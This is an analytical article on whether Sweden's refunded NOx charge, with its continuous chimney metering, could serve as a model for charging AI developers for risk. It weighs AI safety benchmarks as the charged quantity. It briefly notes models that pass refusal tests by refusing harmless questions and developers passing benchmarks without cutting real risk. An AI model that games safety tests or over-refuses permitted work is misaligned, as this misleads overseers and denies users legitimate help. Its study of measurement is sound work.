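# Measurement conditions for refunded charges: stack emissions compared with AI safety metrics

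## How a refunded charge works and what it must measure

A refunded charge makes firms pay for each unit of harm they cause, then returns the money to them in proportion to what they produce. This moves money from firms that do more harm per unit of output than the group's average to firms that do less. The best-known example is Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when fuel burns and that contribute to lung disease and acid rain. Since 1992, operators of large Swedish boilers have paid the charge on each kilogram of NOx they emit and received refunds based on how much energy they produce.

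Some people now want AI developers to pay for the risks their systems create. The Swedish charge is a tempting model because emissions fell while the money stayed in the industry. A common objection is that the charge worked only because of what it measured. Instruments in a chimney can measure kilograms of gas all year round, but no comparable instrument exists for the safety of an AI system.

### The Swedish charge

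Sweden's parliament decided on the charge in 1990. The country wanted to cut national NOx emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1995, but the emission limits for individual plants, in place since 1988, were too weak to achieve this, as Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010) explain in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*. The charge began at SEK 40 per kilogram, about US$5, and is now SEK 50. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner date the increase to 2006, whereas the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025) gives 2008. The agency's accounts support 2008. It charged SEK 544 million on 13,590 tonnes in 2007, which is SEK 40 per kilogram, and SEK 688 million on 13,763 tonnes in 2008, which is SEK 50.

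Sweden's *Environmental Charge on Emissions of Nitrogen Oxides in Energy Production Act* (1990) covers boilers, gas turbines and stationary engines that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of useful heat or electricity a year. The threshold fell from an initial 50 GWh to 40 in 1996 and 25 in 1997, and the number of plants in the scheme rose from about 200 to about 400.

In 2024 the scheme covered 415 production units, which emitted 11,453 tonnes of NOx and produced 65,217 GWh. The agency charged them SEK 573 million, kept about 11 million for its costs and paid back about 561 million, or SEK 8.61 per megawatt-hour. Of the 415 units, 113 got back more than they paid and 302 got back less. Large units tend to emit less NOx per GWh (in 2007 they averaged 194 kg, against 330 kg for the smallest group), and because they produce most of the energy, they lower the average emission rate to a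 level that most units exceed.

NOx forms in a complicated way during combustion, so officials wanted continuous measurement, but the equipment cost too much for small plants. Taxing only large plants would have given the small ones an advantage. Refunding the money removed most of that advantage. It also reduced opposition from polluters, which made a high rate politically possible. France began charging for the same gases in 1990 at about one per cent of the Swedish rate.

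NOx emissions per unit of energy from plants in the scheme then fell by half, from 407 kg per GWh in 1992 to 205 kg in 2007. Most of the fall came in the first three years. The share of plants reporting some kind of NOx abatement rose from 7% in 1992 to 62% a year later. The figure for 2024 was 176 kg per GWh, and the agency describes emissions per unit of energy as stagnant since the 2010s.

It is harder to establish how much of this the charge caused, because hardly anyone monitored plants outside the scheme, so there is no good comparison group. In a survey of 114 plants, operators listed 162 measures they had taken against NOx in the first five years. They said they would not have taken 47% of them without the charge, and attributed 22% mainly to the emission limits and 31% to other reasons, such as saving money. Sterner and Höglund (2000), in *Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments*,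 note that plants joining in 1996 and 1997 started with emission rates close to those of the original plants in 1992, and that their rates then began to fall at once. This is what one would expect if the charge caused the reductions, although Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, with data up to 2007, saw no clear trend among plants producing between 25 and 50 GWh. A comparison of 73 plants' emissions with their legal limits is more persuasive. On average, the plants emitted 40% less than the limits allowed, which the limits gave them no reason to do.

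### What a plant saves by cutting a kilogram

Suppose that a plant emits e kilograms in a year and produces q units of useful energy, while all the plants together emit E and produce Q. The rate is t per kilogram. The plant's total cost C is then

C = c(e, q) + t·e − t·E·(q/Q)

The first term is the cost of producing q while emitting only e, including whatever the plant spends on abatement. The second is the charge. The third is the refund, which is the whole pot of money, t·E, multiplied by the plant's share of output. To keep C as low as possible, the plant should go on cutting emissions until

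marginal abatement cost = t·(1 − q/Q)

where the marginal abatement cost is the cost of removing one more kilogram. The bracket is there because the plant's own payments go into the pot. Cutting a kilogram saves it t, but the pot shrinks by t as well, and a fraction q/Q of that would have come back.

For a plant with a tiny share of output, the bracket is close to 1, and the incentive is almost the same as under a tax with no refund. In Sweden, no owner had produced more than 12% of the energy in any year up to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner's study, so even the largest faced at least 88% of the rate, or about SEK 35 out of 40. In an industry of two equal firms, each would face only half the rate. This matters for AI because few companies train the most capable models.

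A refunded charge also gives plants less reason than a tax does to cut output, because each extra unit of energy earns a refund. Sterner and Höglund estimated that an unrefunded tax at the Swedish rate would have reduced energy output by only 2–3%, so Sweden gave up little by refunding. They warn that the loss could be much larger for greenhouse gases, where cutting output may be an important way to reduce emissions.

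### Three plants and a false reading

Take three plants that each produce 100 GWh. Plant A emits 10 tonnes of NOx, plant B 20 tonnes and plant C 30 tonnes. At SEK 50 per kilogram, they pay SEK 3 million in total. Because they produce equal amounts of energy, each gets SEK 1 million back. The last column shows what happens if C's operator hides 10 of its 30 tonnes.

| Plant | True emissions | Charge (SEK) | Refund (SEK) | Net result (SEK) | Net result if C reports 20 tonnes (SEK) |
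|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 tonnes | 0.5m | 1.0m | +0.5m | +0.33m |
| B | 20 tonnes | 1.0m | 1.0m | 0 | −0.17m |
| C | 30 tonnes | 1.5m | 1.0m | −0.5m | −0.17m |

C's false reading lowers its charge by SEK 0.5 million and its refund by about 0.17 million, so C gains about 0.33 million. A and B each lose about 0.17 million, although nothing at their plants has changed. Competitors therefore bear the cost of a false reading under a refunded charge, whereas the treasury would bear it under an ordinary tax.

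Competitors might police each other if there were only three plants. With 415 units of equal size, C would keep nearly the whole SEK 0.5 million and each of the others would lose about SEK 1,200, which is hardly worth a complaint. Having many plants keeps the incentive to abate strong, but it also weakens the incentive to monitor rivals.

If C in the example had really removed 10 tonnes, its charge and everyone's refund would have changed by the same amounts. An operator therefore earns as much by hiding a kilogram as by removing one, and has a financial reason to fake a reading whenever that costs less than cleaning the gas. A and B also lose as much from an honest improvement at C as from a dishonest one. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner conclude that a refund discourages firms from sharing what they learn, especially small, unpatentable techniques for tuning a boiler. A refunded charge on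 AI risk would have the same drawback, because a developer that published a good safety technique would be helping its rivals to shrink its own refund.

The energy figures have so far been taken on trust, but a plant can also gain by misreporting them. Energy output is the refund basis, the measured output that determines how the revenue is shared. If B overstates its energy by 10%, it gains about SEK 65,000, compared with about SEK 67,000 if it understates its emissions by 10%. For an average plant, then, an error in one figure is worth about as much as an error of the same percentage in the other. The Swedish government's *Enklare regler om kväveoxidavgiften* (2008) also observed that the energy figure could matter as much to the payers' finances as the size of their emissions, and noted that no precise rules existed for measuring it. The government chose not to write any because they would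 have added to firms' paperwork and it had no evidence that the lack of rules had caused practical problems.

The refund basis must also mean the same thing for every firm. Sterner and Höglund describe useful energy as a "reasonably neutral yardstick" for paper mills, power stations and other users of large boilers, but warn that a common output can be hard to define elsewhere. Millock, Nauges and Sterner, in *Environmental Taxes*, give the example of solvent fumes, which come from so many kinds of production that no shared unit of output is obvious. Even in Sweden, the yardstick has had critics. Long before 2024, some pulp and paper firms proposed that each industry have its own scheme. In 2024, plants in that industry paid in about SEK 43 million more than they got back. The government recently proposed including pulp mills' recovery boilers, which had been exempt from the start, in a separate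 group with its own refund, according to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Analysis Green charges*. A charge on AI developers would need a unit of useful output common to chatbots, coding agents and weather prediction systems.

### What the charged quantity has to be

The charged quantity is what the regulator multiplies by the rate to calculate the bill. In Sweden, it is kilograms of NOx. The usual argument is that a charged quantity must meet four conditions, most of which follow from the formula.

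The measured quantity must be scalar, meaning one number on one scale, so that any two cases can be ranked and compared in size. Ranking is not enough, because a regulator that knows only that plant C is dirtier than plant B cannot work out how much more C should pay.

The measured quantity must be additive, so that amounts from different hours, sources and firms can be meaningfully summed. A plant's bill is based on its hourly amounts summed over a year, and the refund depends on E, the sum across all plants. Some of this additivity comes from convention. NOx is a mixture of two gases, and the Act counts both as nitrogen dioxide.

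Continuous metering means measuring the charged quantity itself throughout normal operation, rather than testing it on chosen occasions. It matters for NOx because emissions vary with the temperature and air supply in the furnace, so a plant with low emissions on the day of a test may emit more during the rest of the year. Swedish operators who do not meter pay the charge on assumed emissions. Some charges are not based on continuous metering, such as car taxes based on carbon dioxide per kilometre, which rely on laboratory tests.

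The measured quantity must be hard to fake, and it must be harder to fake when the charge is higher, because a firm gains t·(1 − q/Q) for every kilogram it hides. A meter that is secure enough at a low charge may not be secure enough at a high one, and the Swedish system was designed to have a high charge.

A fifth condition, usually left unstated, is that the measured quantity must track the harm. The formula contains no term for harm, so the charge would collect and refund money in the same way if plants paid for the height of their chimneys. NOx meets this condition fairly well because the gas itself does damage, but some ways of reducing it increase emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrous oxide and ammonia. An estimate from the scheme's first five years put the damage from these increases at about 23% of the total cost of the charge. Danish pesticide policy shows a wider gap. By 1997 Denmark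 had met its goal of halving the kilograms of active ingredient sold, but an index of how many standard doses farmers were applying had fallen by only 8%, against a planned 50%. Both measurements were sound, but a charge on kilograms would have looked much more successful than a charge on doses.

### The argument about AI

An AI safety measure is any number offered as an indicator of how safe an AI system or its developer is. Many come from evaluations, which are sets of tests of what a system can do or how it behaves. A typical measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which testers get a system to do something it should refuse.

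People want to charge for AI risk for the same reason they want to charge for pollution, because developers collect the profits while other people bear much of the danger. A writer in Lawfare argues that the leading firms underinvest in safety, partly because a catastrophe could cost more than any one of them could pay and partly because they are racing each other. Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, proposes tax penalties with the revenue redistributed, which comes close to a refunded charge. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for computing power, where a developer needs fewer permits if independent evaluations show that its safeguards are strong. Such a scheme needs someone to turn evaluations into a number, and there are few ways to do that. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP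 Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on rules that OpenAI had proposed for its own industry, found that measurement methods, thresholds and assessors were among the least developed parts of the proposal, though everything else in it depended on them.

The argument against a refunded charge on AI risk can be put like this:

1. Sweden's refunded charge reduced NOx emissions.
2. It did so because the charged quantity was scalar, additive, continuously metered and hard to fake.
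3. A refunded charge on any other harm needs a charged quantity that meets the same four conditions.
4. No AI safety measure meets them.
5. Therefore a refunded charge on AI risk would not work.

The following sections test each premise, first for pollutants and then for AI. The Swedish results support the first premise reasonably well. The second is harder to prove because Sweden also charged a very high rate, which might have been enough to produce those results on its own.

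The French tax offers a partial check on whether accurate measurement matters. Firms could estimate their emissions from the fuel they burned instead of metering them, so an operator who did this saved no tax by tuning a boiler better. Millock and colleagues studied three industries that paid the tax on NOx and found a significant effect only in chemicals, which they attribute to the lack of meters. The low French rate is a weaker explanation, because sulphur dioxide emissions, taxed by the same law at no higher a rate, responded in two of the three industries. Sulphur dioxide comes from the sulphur in the fuel, so an estimate from fuel use is nearly as good as a measurement. This fits the idea that accurate measurement made the difference. But the results for the two pollutants differ in only one industry, iron and steel, and NOx is also technically harder to reduce.

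If the French comparison supports the second premise, it also weakens the third. The sulphur tax had an effect without continuous metering because a calculation gave almost the same answer. The argument requires the condition to be necessary, but a condition that helped in one case may not be necessary in every case. The fourth premise is ambiguous. It could mean that no AI safety measure meets all four conditions, or that none meets any of them. The first claim is much easier to defend, but it rules out a charge only if a regulator cannot make up for the missing condition.

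## How nitrogen oxides are metered in a Swedish chimney

Operators calculate how many kilograms of NOx they emit from the concentration of NOx in the flue gas (the exhaust from the furnace) and the flow of that gas, because no instrument in the chimney measures the mass directly. Both measurements contain errors, and instruments sometimes fail, so the scheme needs detailed rules about checking the equipment and paying for hours without readings. The Swedish Environmental Protection Agency (Swedish EPA, or Naturvårdsverket) set out most of these rules in *Regulations on measuring equipment for determining environmental charge on emissions* (2017), also known as NFS 2016:13.

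### From flue gas to kilograms

Operators must sample the gas after it has passed through any cleaning equipment. The meter therefore measures what leaves the plant, and an operator gets as much credit for removing NOx from the gas as for producing less of it in the furnace.

NOx consists of nitrogen monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, but some instruments measure only the monoxide. An operator with such an instrument must add 2% for the dioxide, or the share found in the yearly test if that is larger. An operator who has not tested for it adds 10%.

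The operator then averages the concentration and the flow over periods of 30 or 60 minutes. Valid readings must cover at least two-thirds of each period. The operator multiplies the two averages to get the amount of NOx emitted in the period, and the plant is charged for the year's total. For example, if 32,000 cubic metres of gas leave a chimney in an hour and each cubic metre contains 125 milligrams of NOx, the plant has emitted 4 kg and owes SEK 200. After 5,000 such hours, it has emitted 20 tonnes and owes SEK 1 million.

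A concentration below the instrument's detection limit counts as equal to that limit. The operator therefore pays for emissions that nobody has measured, as with the 10% addition for untested nitrogen dioxide.

### Why fuel records are not enough

The fuel a plant burns is a poor guide to its NOx emissions, though estimating them from fuel would be cheaper than measuring them. Some NOx comes from nitrogen in the fuel, and some forms when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in a hot flame. The amount depends on the temperature, the oxygen supply and how long the gas stays hot. Two boilers that burn the same wood chips can therefore emit different amounts, and a single boiler's emissions can vary over the day.

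The flow of flue gas is easier to calculate. The volume of gas from a tonne of fuel depends on what the fuel contains and how much excess air passes through the furnace. Operators may therefore calculate the flow from the quantity and composition of the fuel and a continuous reading of oxygen or carbon dioxide. Naturvårdsverket's guidance for operators, *Vägledning till NFS 2016:13* (2019), accepts this method for uniform fuels but recommends measuring the flow directly if the fuel is mixed or its properties vary during the year. Moisture is a large source of uncertainty, so operators who calculate the flow normally have to verify the fuel's moisture content every month.

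Plants must meter the NOx concentration, which nobody can calculate reliably from the fuel, but they may calculate the flow. Part of a plant's bill may therefore depend on fuel records.

### Checks on the meter

At least once a month, the operator tests the instrument with reference materials. One contains none of the gas being measured, and another contains a known concentration close to the upper end of the plant's normal readings. If the instrument is wrong by more than 4% of the known concentration, the operator must adjust it. For NOx, errors below 2 parts per million are acceptable even if they exceed 4%.

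A failed check also invalidates all the readings since the last successful one. In an example from the guidance, an instrument is 2.0% out on 15 February and 4.1% out on 15 March, so the plant loses its readings from 15 February onwards. An operator can reduce this risk by checking more often or adjusting the instrument before its deviation reaches the limit. The operator has to record the actual deviations in the logbook, not just "OK".

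At least once a year, the operator must also have an accredited laboratory measure the same gas with its own equipment. Units that run for less than 2,000 hours a year need this only every third year. The laboratory and the plant take at least ten pairs of simultaneous readings, usually lasting an hour each. For NOx, the systematic difference between them, the part that does not average out, may be up to 10% of the plant's own average. For flow, the limit is 15% if the laboratory measures the flow directly and 5% if the plant and the laboratory both calculate it from fuel data.

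These are generous limits. If the laboratory's concentration is 10% higher than the plant's and its flow is 15% higher, its estimate of emissions is higher by

1.10 × 1.15 − 1 = 26.5%

A plant could thus still pass while paying for 20 tonnes when the laboratory's readings imply 25.3. If the laboratory were right, the plant would save about SEK 265,000 a year. This is the extreme case, in which both errors reach their limits in the same direction.

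The charge still works despite such errors because the reading of a meter that always reads low still falls when emissions fall. If a meter registers a fraction k of the true emissions and the rate is t, the plant pays t·k for each true kilogram. Cutting a kilogram saves it the same amount, provided its share of the refund is small. In the extreme case, k is 1/1.265, or about 0.79, so the operator saves about SEK 40 per kilogram instead of 50. If every meter in Sweden read 10% low, this would have the same effect as cutting the rate from SEK 50 to 45. Errors that differ between plants are a bigger problem, because they move money to operators who have not earned it.

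Random errors matter less, because they largely cancel out over a year. The readings in the yearly comparison may scatter around the systematic difference with a standard deviation of up to 5%. If hourly errors of that size were independent, the error in the average of 5,000 hours would be 5%/√5,000, or about 0.07%. Real errors are not fully independent, but the total for a year should still be much more precise than any single hourly reading.

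According to the guidance, some requirements are stricter than those for checking permit compliance because operators pay according to the emissions they declare. Checking an emission limit requires only enough accuracy to tell whether a plant exceeds it, but under a charge every kilogram affects the bill, even at a plant far below its limit.

The agency also audits some plants each year, usually on site, to see whether they are measuring and calculating correctly. It coordinates test comparisons to check the laboratories and can correct a plant's charge up to six years later, according to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. The charge falls under tax law, so operators risk financial penalties for incorrect declarations.

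A failed comparison with a laboratory has milder consequences than a failed monthly check. The operator has ten weeks to investigate, and if it finds the cause and promptly corrects it, the agency treats the requirement as met.

Sweden submitted draft amendments to these rules in March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2026), which lists them under the number 2026/0160/SE. The draft, the Swedish EPA's *Regulations amending the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency Regulations on measuring equipment* (2025), keeps the 4%, 10% and 15% limits and the minimum of ten pairs of readings, but the pairs would have to be consecutive. It leaves the starting date blank.

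The most substantial change is to the error allowed in oxygen meters, which is currently 4% of the concentration in the reference gas. Most operators use air, which is about 21% oxygen, so they are allowed an error of 0.84 percentage points. Flue gas contains only about 10% oxygen on average. At that level, a reading 0.84 points too low would understate the flow by about 7% for a plant that calculates its flow. The new limit of 0.40 points would roughly halve this error. The Swedish EPA's *Impact assessment of amendments to Regulations NFS 2016:13 on measuring equipment* (2025) describes the present rule as unfair to operators whose reference gas is closer to the gas they measure.

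The agency had also proposed testing instruments every year for accuracy across their whole range, at a cost of about SEK 7,500 per test, because some operators had missed the test required every three years. The draft keeps the three-year interval.

### When readings are missing

If a plant has a meter but lacks valid readings for some hours, its operator may first estimate emissions for up to 37 hours a month from readings taken under comparable conditions. For further gaps, the operator may use one and a half times the comparable readings, for up to 1,440 hours (60 days) a year. After that, the operator must assume that the plant emits 0.25 grams of NOx per megajoule of fuel. A plant with no meter pays on this basis all year.

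The last rule is a presumptive charge, meaning a charge at an assumed and usually high level that applies unless the firm proves a lower one by measurement. A gigawatt-hour is 3.6 million megajoules, so the assumed emissions are

0.25 g × 3,600,000 = 900 kg per GWh of fuel

The agency publishes averages per GWh of useful energy, and boilers lose some of the energy in their fuel. If a boiler turns 90% of its fuel's energy into useful heat or electricity, the assumed rate becomes 1,000 kg per GWh of useful energy. That is nearly six times the 2024 average of 176 kg and about two and a half times the 1992 average.

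The table shows what this means for two plants, one with the 2024 average emission rate and one at the minimum size for the scheme. The second plant emits 330 kg per GWh, the average for the smallest group in 2007. Both boilers are assumed to be 90% efficient.

| | Average emission rate, 100 GWh | Smallest plant in the scheme, 25 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Metered emissions | 17.6 tonnes | 8.25 tonnes |
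| Charge with a meter | SEK 0.88m | SEK 0.41m |
| Assumed emissions | 100 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Charge without a meter | SEK 5.00m | SEK 1.25m |
| Saving from metering | SEK 4.12m | SEK 0.84m |

Each operator saves several times the cost of a meter by installing one, and so has good reason to prove that its plant is clean. The agency therefore does not bear the burden of proof for unmetered plants.

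The surcharge for shorter gaps works similarly. An operator gains from losing readings only if the plant was emitting more than 1.5 times what it emitted under comparable conditions. According to the guidance, these conditions include the boiler's output, its fuel and whether its cleaning equipment was running, so an operator whose cleaning equipment has broken down cannot fill the gap with readings from a day when it worked. The 37 free hours are easier to exploit because they carry no surcharge, but they make up only about 5% of a month.

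A plant that emitted more than 900 kg of nitrogen oxides per GWh of fuel would pay less without a meter, because the presumptive charge assumes that rate. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, the unit with the highest recorded emissions per unit of energy in 2024 paid the presumptive charge all year. Its recorded figure is therefore an assumption, and its actual emissions may have been higher or lower.

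The surcharge and the presumptive charge together accounted for about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes billed in 2024, or 0.7%. Naturvårdsverket found that 19 of the 288 plants had broken the metering rules that year, mainly through faults in their monthly checks. In 2023, it rejected some of the readings from 20 plants.

However, rejected readings can distort the statistics. In 2018 the agency rejected several companies' measurements, and the substitute figures raised the scheme's total. Average emissions appeared to rise from 170 to 182 kg per GWh, then fell back to 169 the next year. The extra charges also went into the common fund, so competing plants received larger refunds.

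The penalty can also be far larger than the fault. Operators must normally meet every requirement to use their own readings, so a gap in the paperwork can have the same consequence as a broken meter, although the Swedish EPA can grant exemptions or overlook a minor deficiency. When the agency drafted the 2026 amendments, it considered requiring operators to find the cause of every gap in their data. It rejected the idea because a cause is sometimes impossible to find, and it considered the presumptive charge disproportionate for such a failure. Skogsindustrierna, the Swedish forest industry's association, also objected that operators cannot always identify a cause. Under the draft, an operator who cannot find the cause only has to record that.

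### What metering costs and which plants it leaves out

Metering cost SEK 140,000 to 193,000 per plant a year in the scheme's first five years, including yearly calibration. This estimate comes from the survey of 114 plants that Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner use. The agency's estimate, published in 2003, was SEK 100,000.

Metering made up about 20% of the scheme's total cost, compared with about 50% for reducing emissions and 3% for administration by the plants and the agency. The total was SEK 25 to 40 per kilogram of NOx removed, so metering cost roughly SEK 5 to 8 per kilogram.

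A meter costs about the same at small and large plants, but a small plant emits less, so each kilogram costs more to measure. At the early prices, a 25 GWh plant emitting 330 kg per GWh would have spent SEK 17 to 23 on metering for every kilogram it emitted, before spending anything to reduce emissions. A 200 GWh plant emitting 194 kg per GWh would have spent SEK 4 to 5. The small plant would still have bought a meter to avoid the presumptive charge, but the information would have been expensive for society.

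For this reason, the scheme at first covered only the largest plants. As Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner explain, falling monitoring costs and the scheme's early results led Sweden to lower the size threshold in 1996 and 1997. Even then, it covered only about 40% of NOx emissions from stationary combustion in Sweden. The exempt industries include cement, glass and oil refining, where officials feared the costs would be too high.

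The readings that plants paid for also helped them run their boilers. About a third of the emission reductions between 1992 and 1996 cost little or nothing. Operators achieved them by tuning combustion, for example by adjusting the air supply. They already tuned their boilers continually for other reasons, and the meter let them take NOx into account as well. Some did not regard this tuning as an extra cost, so the survey may understate the staff time involved.

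A charge based on fuel records, like the one many French firms paid, would not have rewarded such tuning. But plants began paying for NOx and metering it continuously under the same scheme, so we cannot tell from the survey how many operators would have made these adjustments with a meter but no charge.

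## Can AI safety be expressed as one number?

A Swedish plant's bill depends on one number, the kilograms of NOx it emitted during the year. It is also easy to produce a single number for the safety of an AI system, for example by averaging its test scores. But a refunded charge multiplies each firm's number by a rate and compares the firm with the average, and these calculations are not meaningful for every kind of number.

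### What a charge needs from a scale

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also has equal units, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30. A ratio scale adds a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one amount is twice another. Mass is measured on a ratio scale, so it makes sense to charge twice as much for 20 kg as for 10 kg.

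Suppose a regulator gives three developers of equal size grades of 1, 2 and 3 for the danger of their systems, and bases a refunded charge on those grades. The average is 2, so the middle developer breaks even. If the worst grade were 6 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the average would be 3 and the middle developer would make money. An ordinal scale only ranks the developers, so it gives the regulator no reason to choose 3 over 6.

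A true zero matters less, because the refund can cancel an error in it. Let s be a firm's score per unit of output, q its output and s̄ the average score of all firms, weighted by output. The firm pays t·s·q and gets back t·s̄·q, so

net payment = t·q·(s − s̄)

Adding the same amount to every score raises the average by that amount, so each score's difference from the average stays the same. If all the meters in the earlier three-plant example read 50 kg per GWh too high, the plants would pay SEK 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 million, and each would get back SEK 1.25 million. Plant A would still gain SEK 0.5 million, and plant C would still lose the same amount. A regulator could therefore run a refunded charge without knowing what a perfectly safe system would score. The scores would still need equal units, because each net payment depends on how far a score is from the average.

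### How pollutants become single numbers

Sweden counts both gases in NOx, nitrogen monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, as nitrogen dioxide. This follows the chemistry closely, because each molecule of either gas contains one nitrogen atom and the monoxide turns into the dioxide in air. Nitrogen monoxide has lighter molecules, so a kilogram of it counts as about 1.5 kg of nitrogen dioxide.

Governments add up greenhouse gases using a convention called global warming potential, which compares the heat that a kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen period with the heat that a kilogram of carbon dioxide traps. Methane traps a lot of heat but breaks down within decades, so its potential is about 80 over 20 years and about 28 over 100. If one plant emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and another emits 20 tonnes of methane, the methane plant is less harmful over 100 years, when its emissions count as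 560 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but more harmful over 20 years, when they count as 1,600.

Sweden also got its single number by leaving other pollutants out of the charge. Cutting NOx increased some of them, and the damage from those increases made up 23% of the scheme's cost, or roughly SEK 6 to 9 for every kilogram of NOx removed. That estimate relied on a price for each gas, based on the environmental agency's damage estimates and existing charges for pollutants with similar effects. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner warn that such values are difficult to estimate.

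An AI regulator could copy either method. It could weight several harms and add them up, or charge for one kind of bad behaviour and ignore the rest.

### A tax on misalignment

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a tax that takes the first approach to its limit:

T = R·M

The charge is R × M, where R is the revenue from an AI system and M is its misalignment. M runs from 0 for a system whose effects fully match what people want to 1 for a completely misaligned one. A system that earns $10 billion and has an M of 0.2 would owe $2 billion. An error of 0.01 in M would change that bill by $100 million.

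To find M, a public body would ask people around the world to vote on statements about the future they want. Software would then predict the effects of the AI system's actions and compare them with the votes. Calculating M requires one rule for combining different people's wishes and another for combining different statements. Konya and colleagues leave the choice of both rules open, and acknowledge that no rule for combining people's wishes is obviously correct.

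They also suggest that the tax might rise more steeply as M grows. If it rose with the square of M, the tax on the same system would be $400 million instead of $2 billion. If M had equal units, the choice between the two formulas would depend on how quickly harm grows with misalignment. But if M only ranks systems, its square ranks them in the same order, and the measurement gives no reason to prefer either formula. Refunding the tax in proportion to revenue would remove the need to know what an M of 0 looks like, but it would not solve this problem.

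An alternative in the same work is a licence that requires a system to reach a minimum level of alignment. This only requires ranking systems by alignment and agreeing on the minimum. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a similar idea, lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on chosen safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They consider it fragile because firms might pass the test while changing little about the underlying risk. Like Sweden's emission limits, a pass mark also gives developers no reason to improve once they have passed.

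### Whether refusal is one attribute

Overall alignment is hard to measure, so it might be better to base a charge on a narrower attribute, such as a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a well-known set of tests measures this tendency. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure.

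The tests come from HELM Safety, a Stanford project that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure refusal. On three of those four, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, and almost every model passed nearly all of them. A charge based on these three benchmarks would give most developers nearly the same bill, and chance would account for much of the differences between bills. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

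The fourth benchmark, HarmBench, still distinguishes between the models, which pass 67% of its items on average. Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 items. About half of the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request in a longer text, and a quarter ask for copyrighted material. A model passed an item only if two AI judges both gave its response full marks.

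If a single attribute explains the results, one score for each model, together with facts about each item such as its difficulty, should predict which items the model passes. The researchers held back a fifth of the results, fitted statistical models to the rest and predicted the missing ones. They graded the predictions by log-loss:

log-loss = the average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. A prediction that is certain and correct scores 0. A prediction of 50% scores 0.69 either way, and one that gave the actual result only a 1% chance scores 4.6. Lower is better.

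| Basis of the prediction | Log-loss | Equivalent probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate of 67% | 0.63 | 53% |
| One score per model, standard version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One score per model, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three scores per model, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |

The top row is a simple calculation for comparison. The figure of 0.470 makes the single score look worse than it is, because an even simpler version with one score per model reached 0.330. The fairest comparison is between 0.322 for one score and 0.258 for three. Three scores clearly predicted better in all five random divisions of the data, but one score already gives about five-sixths of their improvement over the overall pass rate.

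Much of the remaining gap comes from copyright. Whether a model can reproduce a protected text depends largely on what it memorised in training, and little on how readily it refuses requests. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one score and 0.278 with two, a difference of about one percentage point in the equivalent probability. For dangerous requests alone, a single refusal score therefore loses little information about this group of models.

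However, even a small statistical loss can change how much a company is charged. When the researchers matched OpenAI's models with Anthropic's on overall score, the two groups still differed on 13 items, but they differed on only one when matched separately for each type of request. This suggests that the companies' models have different strengths, so a regulator that added more copyright items to the test could shift the charge from one company to the other. The comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, and models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the exact number of items means little.

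### Tests that share a name

A regulator that distrusted one benchmark might average several on the same subject. This works best if the benchmarks broadly agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings and measured how similarly the others ranked the models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

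Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. Among tests of refusal, tests of bias and tests of whether a model can recognise unsafe content, many pairs had near-zero or negative correlations. A developer could therefore gain money under one refusal benchmark and lose it under another.

Results on individual questions followed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted these results using either one shared ability for each pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.012 for pairs that tested the same capability and by 0.032 for pairs that tested the same safety attribute. An attribute such as bias may consist of several different things, so they do not conclude that the safety tests are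 badly made. The overall pattern held for models from before and after October 2024, so it is not limited to one generation.

The way a benchmark is scored also affects its rankings. Benchmarks scored by an AI judge tended to produce similar rankings, whatever their subject. When the researchers separated benchmarks that used an AI judge from those that didn't, sharing a subject no longer predicted similar rankings.

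Some safety tests may measure capability rather than safety. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for new models. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Models' accuracy on BBQ matched their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests.

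Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. A refunded charge based on such a benchmark would pay developers to make their models more capable, which they already have strong commercial reasons to do. It could also reward them for making models more dangerous, since a more capable model can give better help to someone planning an attack.

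A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, including harmless questions, so researchers have built separate tests of over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other. A charge based only on refusal scores would therefore favour overcautious models. To combine both scores into one number, a regulator would have to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer.

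### How the weights decide who pays

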